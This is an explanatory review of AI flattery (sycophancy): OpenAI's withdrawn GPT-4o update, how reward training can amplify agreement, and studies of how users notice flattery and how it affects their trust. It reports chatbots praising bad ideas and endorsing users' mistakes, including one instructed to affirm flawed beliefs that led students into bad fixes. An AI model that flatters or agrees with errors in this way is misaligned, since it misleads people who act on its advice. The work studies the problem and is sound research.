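# Who notices AI flattery, and what noticing does to their trust

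## What AI flattery is, and what it means to trust an AI the right amount

AI flattery, or sycophancy, is an AI system giving a user more agreement, praise or validation than their claim, work or conduct warrants. It matters mostly because people now ask chatbots about their business plans, drafts and private troubles, and some act on the replies.

In a crude example of AI flattery from April 2025, a user told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius", in a reply that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted at length. It credited the user with thinking through production, safety, marketing and positioning, and claimed, without offering evidence, that people were hungry for such a product. It also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture, according to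 the title of the user's Reddit post.

That user seems to have been joking and probably lost nothing, so a serious example is more useful. Suppose a café owner wants to spend $30,000 of savings on a second branch. Two cafés on the chosen street have closed in the past year, and her forecast assumes twice as many customers as her first branch gets. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks for an opinion.

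### Overt praise and silent agreement

The reply could flatter her in two ways. One is overt praise, such as saying that the plan is bold, the research is impressive, and she clearly has an instinct for this. The other is silent agreement, where the reply tidies up the forecast, drafts the loan application, and suggests some suppliers, but never mentions the two closed cafés. Someone looking for effusive praise would find the second reply sober and professional, even though it doesn't question the weakest number in the plan.

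An AI can praise a user without agreeing with their mistakes, agree without praising, or do both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. The model could drop the praise and still give the wrong answer, or correct the answer to 6 and still call the user brilliant. The two behaviours also seem to be separate inside a model, since the researchers could increase or reduce either one there with little effect on the other. Stopping a chatbot from gushing therefore does not necessarily stop it from agreeing with mistakes.

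Neither praise nor agreement is a fault in itself. If the café plan were sound, a reply that approved of it would just be accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, which can include leaving out a relevant concern. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compares the amount of praise in a reply with the amount the context warrants, which depends on how good the contribution is and how much one would expect from the person who made it. A five-year-old who gets a simple sum right has earned an enthusiastic "great job", but an engineer who does the same has not. The measure counts only praise above the warranted amount, so a reply that praises too little scores zero.

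People disagree about what the context warrants. When the same researchers gave two veteran schoolteachers a definition of praise and asked which replies contained too much of it, the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So in any study of who notices flattery, a participant who doesn't flag a reply may have missed the flattery, or may just have a more generous standard than the researcher.

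Definitions also vary in breadth. Some authors count only agreement with a false belief. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots in conversations with no clearly right answer, covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The broad definition suits the café owner's case better, because nobody can look up whether her second branch will succeed.

A human flatterer usually wants something, but an AI that flatters may have no such motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes human sycophancy as deliberate manoeuvring for personal or professional gain, and AI sycophancy as a result of training data, training objectives and design choices. A company may still profit from a chatbot that people enjoy, so users can reasonably be suspicious of how the company built the product.

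### Why models flatter, and the update that OpenAI withdrew

Training on human approval explains much of AI flattery. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this can magnify a bias among the raters. Suppose raters pick an agreeing reply over an otherwise similar correcting one 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher. If the system then drafts four replies, each as likely to agree as to correct, and returns the one with the highest score, it will return an agreeing reply about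 94% of the time, because it returns a correction only when all four drafts are corrections. Real replies also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which the reward model scores too, so the effect can be much weaker. The mechanism requires that agreeing replies be over-represented among those with high scores.

The strength of raters' preference for agreement is less certain than people often assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, found only a weak preference for validating replies in three collections of human ratings, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate anyway. They point to other sources of pressure towards agreement, including automated graders instructed to reward qualities such as supportiveness, and user profiles that the chatbot receives along with the question. Deliberate friendliness may add to this pressure. *Training language models to be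 warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that models trained for warmth endorsed users' mistaken beliefs more often.

The novelty-gift reply came from the best-known failure of this kind. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Complaints spread over the weekend. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded in a post, reported by VentureBeat (2025), that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback.

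OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, a small number of ordinary users had tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' approval.

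Many people noticed the flattery quickly, but the episode is weak evidence of how well people notice flattery in general. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and public complaints don't show what share of them saw anything wrong. This flattery was also unusually easy to notice because it was blatant, the personality had changed within days, which gave regular users a recent comparison, and examples circulating online showed others what to look for. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports a warning from AI experts that later sycophancy may be more skilful and harder to detect. Milder flattery also continued after the withdrawal. In their 2026 work on praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15% of replies from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4.

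### Noticing, liking, trusting and influence

The trial users and the expert testers were reacting to the same model, but their reactions were not answers to the same question. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply. It does not record whether they saw that the reply was too kind. At least four things can vary from one person to the next here, and both everyday talk and research tend to run them together:

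- Noticing is recognising that a reply is more agreeable than it should be, either unprompted or when someone asks.
- Liking is enjoying the reply, or the chatbot, and wanting more of it.
- Trusting is holding the attitude that one can depend on the AI.
- Influence is the change that the reply makes in a person's beliefs, confidence or intentions, whatever that person thinks of the AI.

The café owner can be good at noticing flattery and still be swayed by the reply. Suppose she gives the new branch an even chance of success before asking the chatbot. The reply opens with "brilliant", and she rolls her eyes because she knows that chatbots talk like this. She would tell a friend that it flatters people. But the reply also lists four reasons why the street might be about to recover, only one of which she had thought of, and by the end she has raised her estimate from 50% to 65%.

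This could happen in several ways. She may have discounted the compliments and treated the rest as a neutral assessment, even though the same bias had influenced which reasons the AI gave. She may have noticed the open praise but missed the unspoken agreement, so that her customer forecast now feels as if someone else has checked it. Or the praise may have influenced her even though she noticed it. Du and colleagues and the 2026 work on praise both cite experiments in which computer flattery pleased people who knew it was insincere.

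If the chatbot would have praised a bad plan as warmly as a good one, its praise carries no information about this plan. The sensible response is to discount the praise completely, which means giving it no weight. That leaves her at 50%, as if the chatbot had never given a verdict. It doesn't lower her to 40%, because the praise isn't evidence against the plan either. Any of the four reasons that she can check herself may still deserve some weight, provided she also looks for reasons the reply left out.

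Other combinations are possible. Her business partner might read the same reply, take every compliment as sincere, and come to no harm because he doubts that a chatbot knows anything about cafés. A third reader might notice the flattery and enjoy it anyway. Attachment to GPT-4o shows how strong liking can be, even after public ridicule of the model's manner. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes supporters who were still campaigning to save the model in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. One of them praised the way it kept up with jokes and tone. The article does not establish which of the model's habits they miss, so it does not show that they want flattery or that they cannot recognise it.

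Someone who calls every friendly reply flattery will notice all the flattery but will also mislabel praise that good work earned. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart, while response bias is a general tendency to call replies flattery. If a study shows people only flattering replies, researchers cannot tell whether a reader who identifies them is perceptive or cynical.

### The right amount of trust

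Trust is also different from reliance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controls and similar machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is acting on what the machine does or says. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. The café owner might distrust the chatbot's view of her lease and follow it anyway because she can't afford a solicitor. Or she might trust it and still not act because the bank has refused the loan.

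Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific, since a person can trust the whole machine or one of its functions. For chatbots, specificity may matter more than calibration. The same system might be excellent at finding an arithmetic slip in a spreadsheet, decent at explaining a clause in a lease, and close to useless at judging its user's own idea, so no single level of trust fits all three jobs.

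Poor calibration can lead to two opposite errors, and their standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on a machine where it is unreliable. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Disuse is neglecting a machine where it is reliable, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The café owner misuses the chatbot if she signs the lease because it praised her plan. It is disuse if the praise annoys her so much that she stops using the chatbot to check her arithmetic, which it does well.

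A drop in trust after someone notices flattery therefore doesn't necessarily make their trust more accurate. Two users might both lower their rating of a chatbot from 8 out of 10 to 5. If one had been asking it to judge her own work and the other had been asking it to convert units, the first user's trust is probably more accurate than before and the second's less. Averaging their scores would show that noticing flattery reduces trust, but not whether the change was justified.

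One remaining question is who notices AI flattery. Plausible candidates are people high in need for cognition (a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking), people with more AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and fail), and people high in sensory-processing sensitivity (a temperament trait that involves processing subtle stimuli more deeply and reacting to them more strongly). Few studies have measured any of these traits alongside AI flattery, so much of the evidence for each has to come from research on human flatterers or older kinds of automation. The other question is what noticing does to trust. If the café owner sees through the praise, she might stop asking the AI to judge her plans but still use it for help with the spreadsheet. Or she might stop using it altogether and make mistakes doing the sums herself.

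## How noticing and trust calibration are measured

A researcher who wants to know whether the café owner noticed the flattery could interview her afterwards and see whether she brings it up. The researcher could also ask her to rate how far the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", or to sort a stack of replies into those that flatter and those that give deserved praise. The owner could easily sort the replies well without having mentioned flattery in the interview. Any figure for how many people notice AI flattery therefore depends on which method the researchers used.

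In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it, although the concept makes little sense without a person to flatter.

### Interviews, ratings and sorting

An open interview is the strictest test of noticing, because people count as having noticed only if they see that something is off, remember it, blame the chatbot for it and think it worth mentioning. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a debugging experiment, 24 students each used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Only seven described a difference in agreeableness, but twelve described over-agreeable chatbots they had used outside the experiment once the interviewers raised the subject. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) uses online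 forum posts, which are also unprompted, to describe how ChatGPT users notice it flattering them. These posts can't be used to estimate what share of users notice, because people who noticed nothing have no reason to post.

A rating scale introduces the idea of flattery, so people who would never have raised it themselves can still agree that the chatbot was a bit too flattering. Everyone who completes the scale gives a number, so researchers need a cut-off to calculate a rate of noticing, and it isn't obvious whether 3 out of 5 should count. The wording of the items also affects what the scale measures. The six-item Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) includes an item on whether the assistant would have agreed with someone clearly in the wrong, which comes close to measuring discounting.

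Sorting prompts people more, since the instructions tell them there is flattery to find and they must judge every reply. If half the replies are flattery and half are warranted approval, guessing gets about half of them right. The main advantage of sorting is that it includes warranted approval, so it can show when people mistake that approval for flattery as well as when they miss flattery.

The same people could rarely report flattery in interviews and still score well when asked to sort for it. Interview results depend on whether people were looking for flattery, while sorting scores depend on whether they can recognize it when they look. Interviews are probably the better guide for the café owner, because nobody will be prompting her to check.

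### The Social Sycophancy Scale

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is the most carefully developed questionnaire so far. Its developers recruited 877 people online in three samples of 291, 291 and 295. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on a list of statements.

The first sample rated conversations about stress using 30 statements drawn from earlier papers and dictionary definitions. The chatbots hardly ever disagreed with anyone, so the statements about disagreement were of little use. For the second sample, the researchers cut the list to 16 statements and switched to conversations about moral and personal matters. They had instructed one chatbot to agree and flatter, and another to challenge the user's view. Eight statements remained, in three groups, or facets. The third sample rated new conversations to test this structure,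 which mostly held up. Three facets fitted the answers clearly better than a single overall factor, but one measure of fit fell just short of the usual standard, apparently because two of the statements are near-duplicates.

| Facet | What readers rated | Flattering v. challenging chatbot, second sample | Same, third sample | Correlation with trust, second and third samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
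| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; disagreed with the user's points (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 v. 2.70 | 4.20 v. 3.01 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 v. 2.17 | 3.64 v. 2.37 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement at engaging with the user | 3.93 v. 3.51 | 4.01 v. 3.61 | 0.24, 0.25 |

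Readers who saw more obsequiousness in the chatbot trusted it less, rated its information as poorer and were less inclined to use it. Those who saw more excitement rated it more favourably on all three. Uncritical agreement correlated with seeing the chatbot as empathetic (0.34 in both samples) but had almost no relation to trust or to the perceived quality of the information, so readers who noticed it don't seem to have held it against the chatbot. Because obsequiousness and excitement had opposite relations to trust, the total score correlated only slightly with trust (−0.08 and −0.11) and hides most of these differences when reported alone.

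These correlations don't establish what caused what. Readers may have trusted a chatbot less because of its flattery, or people who distrust chatbots may be quicker to notice flattery.

The scale also doesn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved, which is a more serious problem for finding out who notices flattery. Two of the three agreement items record whether the chatbot disagreed or asked questions, but none of the three records whether it should have. If the café plan were excellent and the chatbot accurately said so, it would still score high. The comparison chatbot was instructed to challenge people, so no participant had to tell flattery from earned approval. And because each participant rated only one conversation, a high rating could come from someone perceptive or from someone who thinks all chatbots flatter.

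The researchers also had three language models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) fill in the scale for 838 conversations. The models' scores for the two chatbots differed by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the people in the second sample. Each model applied one standard throughout, while each human rating came from a different person with a different idea of what "excessive" means, which widens the spread of human scores. The models were therefore not necessarily twice as perceptive as the people.

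### Readers and recipients

All 877 participants read somebody else's chat. The scale's developers acknowledge this limitation and suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to the person who receives it. If the café owner believes in her forecast, she will think a chatbot that accepts it has understood her business. A stranger reading the same exchange has no such belief to protect and doesn't get the pleasure of being complimented.

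Du and colleagues point out that bystanders often see people flatter each other in meetings and classrooms, but normally only the user sees a chatbot's flattery. Studies of outside readers may therefore overstate how much flattery users notice. Having users and outside readers rate the same replies would test this directly.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, in live conversations with one of four versions of the same model. The researchers told one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth on its default behaviour. People rated the strongly sycophantic version about as respectful, satisfying and trustworthy as the default. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than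 all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. These results seem at odds with the distaste for obsequiousness among people reading other people's chats, but the topics and instructions differed. We also can't tell from ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust whether anyone noticed the flattery and liked it anyway.

### Telling flattery from warranted approval

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse tasks like spotting a faint blip on a noisy screen, suits the sorting test well. It assumes that every reply gives the reader some impression of how flattering it is. Flattering replies give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from flattering and non-flattering replies overlap. The reader calls a reply flattery when the impression passes a personal threshold.

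Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, a definition that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated classifiers. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of flattering replies that the reader flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of warranted replies that the reader flags by mistake):

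d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 20% becomes −0.84 and 60% becomes 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each flag 80% of the flattering replies. Ana wrongly flags 20% of the warranted ones, and Ben wrongly flags 60%. Ana's d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and her c is 0, so she has no bias toward or against flagging. Ben's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and his c is about −0.55. The negative c means that he has a low threshold for flagging a reply, which his hit rate alone wouldn't show.

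The difference grows when flattery is uncommon. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15% of replies from GPT-5.4. If Ana and Ben each read 100 replies with that rate of overpraise, both might catch 12 of the 15 that overpraise. If Ana also flagged 17 of the other 85, only about 41% of her flags would be right, even though she is fairly good at detecting flattery. If Ben flagged 51 of the 85, only 19% of his would be right.

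If a reader flags every flattering reply, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items, and does the same for false alarms. Someone who catches 10 out of 10 then gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

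Using too few replies is a bigger problem. With ten replies of each kind, Ana's expected result is eight hits and two false alarms, a d′ of 1.68. One more hit and one fewer false alarm would raise her d′ to 2.56, while one fewer hit and one more false alarm would lower it to 1.05. A researcher who wants to link sensitivity to personality needs each person to judge many replies, or chance will obscure the differences between people.

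The teammate study is otherwise a useful model for research on flattery. Its researchers calculated a d′ for each participant and correlated it with AI literacy and the Big Five personality traits. A flattery study could use much the same design, replacing the question "AI or human?" with "flattering or warranted?" It would also show whether people with more of a trait such as need for cognition are better at detecting flattery or merely more inclined to label a response as flattering.

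### Measuring calibrated trust

Naveed and Fain tested a default and an accuracy-first version of an AI model on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. But people trusted the accuracy-first version less, rating it 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the default. These results can't show whether people's trust was well calibrated, because the raters had been discussing policy questions with no agreed answer and never saw the factual test. To assess calibration, researchers have to measure trust and reliability on the same task.

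Researchers also have to record separately what people do when the AI's agreement is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users 100 times and is right 70 times. The correct decisions are to accept those 70 replies and reject the other 30.

| Habit | Right replies accepted (of 70) | Wrong replies rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 63 | 3 | 66 |
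| Accepts 30% of everything | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Accepts 80% of right replies and 30% of wrong ones | 56 | 21 | 77 |

Suppose a user who accepts nearly every reply notices the flattery and becomes suspicious of all of them. The drop in acceptance from 90% to 30% would look like healthy scepticism on a trust questionnaire, but the user would make 24 fewer correct decisions. The discerning user accepts 65 replies and makes 77 correct decisions. Someone who accepted 65% of replies at random would have the same overall reliance but make only 56 correct decisions on average.

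Blanket suspicion sometimes works better than blanket trust. If only 30 of the 100 agreeing replies were right, accepting 30% of everything would give 58 correct decisions and accepting 90% would give 34. The discerning user would still do best, with 73. These totals count every error equally, but signing a bad lease costs the café owner far more than ignoring a sound tip about suppliers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the signal detection formulas to decisions about whether to take AI advice. Here a hit means following correct advice, and a false alarm means following incorrect advice. A suspicious person therefore has a positive c, whereas the same person would have a negative c when flagging flattery. Across ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, people whose first judgement differed from the AI's switched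 to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means people barely distinguished good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they mostly kept their first judgement.

That model is poorly suited to measuring flattery because Berger and colleagues assume that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them. This is reasonable for a diagnosis with two possible answers, but flattery usually is agreement, and it may make people surer of themselves or stop them checking. If the café owner already favours the new branch and the chatbot encourages her, her choice stays the same and the model counts this as no influence, even though her confidence in success has risen from 50% to 65%.

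Studies of flattery therefore need to record confidence before and after the conversation. *Invisible Saboteurs* did this by having students rate twelve statements about the debugging task from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). The researchers also searched each student's work for cases where the student asked a question containing a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on the confirmation. They coded these cases as over-reliance. They coded ignoring a bad confirmation as appropriate self-reliance and ignoring helpful advice as under-reliance.

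### When there is no answer key

Measuring trust calibration requires knowing which replies were right. The debugging researchers knew because they had planted the bugs. There is no such record of the right answer for whether to open a second café or apologise to a sister, and the outcome doesn't fully settle the question, because good plans sometimes fail. In the experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people reported more trust in a sycophantic adviser than in a non-sycophantic one. Whether they trusted it too much depends partly on who was in the wrong in each conflict.

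Researchers usually set the level of flattery themselves. They write different instructions for two or more chatbots and use those instructions to classify which one flatters. The instructions should differ only in how much flattery they ask for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its sycophantic and neutral chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, then confirmed the intended difference by analysing the replies and asking participants. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and warmth together, so they can't tell which one people were responding to.

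Checking a chatbot's replies matters because instructions don't always produce the intended behavior. When Naveed and Fain ran published tests on their four chatbot versions, the mildly and strongly sycophantic ones both validated users in 94% of replies, but differed more in how often they accepted the user's framing of a situation (59% and 72%). The default version, which many experiments would use as the neutral comparison, validated users 78% of the time and accepted their framing 50% of the time. An experiment that compares a flattering chatbot with an ordinary one may therefore be comparing a lot of flattery with somewhat less.

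Even a successful manipulation shows only that the chatbot is flattering overall, not that each reply is flattery. A chatbot instructed to agree will sometimes agree with a person who is right. If a perceptive reader doesn't flag that reply as flattery, the study would count it as a miss and underestimate the reader's sensitivity.

Some methods look for inconsistency instead. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that describe one conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often each version of the model cleared both parties of blame. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7% of pairs and the accuracy-first version in 19.4%. A high rate signals a problem without anyone having to decide who was really at fault, but it doesn't identify which of the two verdicts was the flattering one. Across 30 tasks, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot made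 people's choices diverge or converge. Choices should diverge if a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already lean. This measures influence by what people chose rather than by the chatbot's tone.

Expert judgement can also serve as an answer key, but it takes many experts. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average ratings were very reliable (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were not (0.18). By the standard formula for pooling raters, a panel would need about 18 experts to reach a good reliability of 0.8, so researchers who have two or three colleagues label their materials could get a rather arbitrary key. The experts easily recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic (an average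 of 1.74) but were nearly neutral about language that merely conveys deference (0.21), so even a large panel would give a clearer key for overt praise than for a deferential tone.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, found a way to label single replies as sycophantic without experts. They asked a model 30 times whether some everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers agreed. They then asked again in a new conversation, where the user stated the opposite preference without giving an argument. If the model changed sides, they labelled the reply sycophantic. The rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 5% to 56% across 17 models.

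The method assumes that a bare preference is no reason to change the advice, which is questionable for personal choices. If someone likes a hobby, that is some evidence it would be good for them. Reversals were common on education (39%) and relationships (32%) and rare on the environment (7%), and the researchers suggest that models change their advice where people are entitled to their own tastes. The method also misses cases where the model would have approved of a bad idea from the start.

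Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could identify sycophantic replies from the text alone. They had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so the replies contained few compliments or similar giveaways. Given one sycophantic and one steadfast reply, their best detector would rank them correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two small language models without special training did worse, at 54% and 59%. Stronger models might do better, and so might people, who know what they said to the chatbot. But when a model agrees without mentioning the user's preference, the main evidence of flattery may be what it would have told someone else, which users don't normally see.

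## What users notice and what they miss

Few people ever see what a blunter chatbot would have told them, but the 24 students in *Invisible Saboteurs*, the debugging experiment, could compare the two. Each spent part of a 90-minute session with a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and part with one that corrected them. When an interviewer then asked whether the chatbots had differed, half said they had noticed no difference.

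### Two chatbots and eight planted errors

The students were undergraduates who knew the vocabulary of machine learning but were not experts. They averaged about three right answers on a five-question screening test. The researchers gave each student two short programs that trained prediction models badly. One model was meant to pick out high earners, and the other to judge the quality of wine. Each program had four planted errors. For example, one error was not allowing for training data that had ten low earners for every high earner. Before starting, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to share these theories with the chatbot.

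Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and both received notes on the student's likely misconceptions from a hidden third model that had the solutions. The corrective chatbot got no further guidance on whether to agree, and it mostly corrected the student's mistakes. The sycophantic one had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, never to correct them, and to write code for a wrong method if asked. Its replies weren't necessarily more complimentary. In the researchers' illustration of the two styles, the sycophantic chatbot calls a mistaken idea "well-founded", while the corrective one opens with "Great idea" and then corrects it, so a student looking only for compliments would have struggled to tell them apart.

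On a scale where 0% is the original model and 100% is a fully repaired one, students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the model worse. Students asked both chatbots about the same proportion of questions based on misconceptions and followed their advice about equally often, but the advice they followed from the sycophantic chatbot was much worse. The researchers classified about 47% of students' time with the sycophantic chatbot as over-reliance on bad advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one. The gap is probably wider than it would be in normal use, because an ordinary chatbot isn't given a list of its user's misconceptions.

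Yet the students reported no significant difference in how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they found the two chatbots, though an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a modest difference. They did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, felt more engaged when using it and thought their model had improved more. They seem to have noticed some of the effects of sycophancy without blaming the chatbot for them.

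In the interviews, seven students (29%) noticed the sycophancy, describing one chatbot as more agreeable or saying that it reinforced their ideas or offered fewer alternatives. Five mentioned another difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve reported none. The 29% is a rough figure because a sample this small is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 49%, and because the categories overlap somewhat. One of the five, whom the researchers counted as commenting on tone, also said that the corrective chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality", which sounds a lot like noticing the sycophancy. Students also had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot. Many who at first said they had noticed nothing described some discrepancies when the interviewer pressed them.

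### Blaming the prompt

Many students saw the chatbots behave differently but attributed this to their own prompts. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their questions were irrelevant or uninformed. Another assumed that it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked it anything open-ended. One of the seven students who noticed the sycophancy said that the chatbot "just validated my ideas" but still added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

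Blaming the prompt is a mistake, because the corrective chatbot received about as many misguided questions and usually corrected them. The mistake is reasonable, though. Prompts do affect replies, the two programs contained different errors, and a student who suggested a wrong fix did lead the chatbot to give bad advice. A student who blames the prompt will plan to ask better questions next time and will see no reason to trust the chatbot less. The café owner could reason the same way. If the chatbot never mentions the two closed cafés, she may later decide that she should have asked about the street.

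Knowing that chatbots flatter people didn't seem to help students notice it much. Four of the twelve students who described over-agreeable chatbots from everyday life noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the twelve who described none. One student who said that agreement from a chatbot "makes me take things with a grain of salt" had still blamed the poor session on their own questions.

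Noticing didn't reliably protect users either. Two of the seven had relied too heavily on the sycophantic chatbot. One asked about a fix that the program didn't need, received code for it, and spent several turns trying to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Both students may have recognised the pattern only in the interview, after they had used both chatbots and could compare them, when it was too late to change what they did.

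### Experience, noticing and resisting

None of the factors the researchers tested significantly predicted which students noticed. The main predictors in their logistic regression were knowledge of machine learning and prior chatbot use, each classed as high or low. They also included the interaction between the two, how much more each student's beliefs had improved with the corrective chatbot, and how much more successful the student had felt with it.

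That isn't evidence that experience makes no difference. The estimate for high chatbot use was −8.88 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 7.11. The 95% interval is therefore

−8.88 ± 1.96 × 7.11, or about −22.8 to +5.1.

At the lower end, heavy users would almost never notice sycophancy. At the upper end, their odds of noticing would be more than 150 times those of light users. Because of the interaction, the −8.88 also applies, as the equation is written, only to a student who answered the knowledge test perfectly and with full confidence. For a student with an average score, the same equation gives about +15, which is just as implausible in the opposite direction. A model with five predictors and only seven people who noticed can be expected to give estimates this unstable. There were too few people to tell whether experienced users notice more.

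Prior use did seem to affect what students came to believe. The researchers turned the students' confidence ratings from before and after each session into an accuracy score, from −100 (confidently wrong) to 100 (confidently right). After adjusting for starting scores, light users scored about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the corrective one. Among heavy users, the gap was about 4 points.

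This result is fragile because the difference between heavy and light users is only about twice its standard error, and the equation has no separate term for heavy use. If heavy users learned more from any chatbot, part of that advantage could show up as protection against the sycophantic one. Still, it's plausible that some heavy users resisted bad advice without noticing the flattery, perhaps because they habitually check code before building on it.

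### Compliments give flattery away

The debugging chatbots differed mainly in whether they agreed with mistakes, while Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, for about six minutes on average. Every version had instructions to begin with a balanced overview and then ask for the person's opinion. Two then shifted towards that opinion and argued only for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one version paid compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

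Afterwards, people rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by answering whether its replies felt artificial or insincere, and whether it was pretending something just to please its users. Sun and Wang reverse-scored the answers, so a higher score out of 7 means people were less suspicious.

| Tone | Shifted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
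| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Shifting its stance made the chatbot seem less authentic when it paid compliments but more authentic when its tone was neutral. The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

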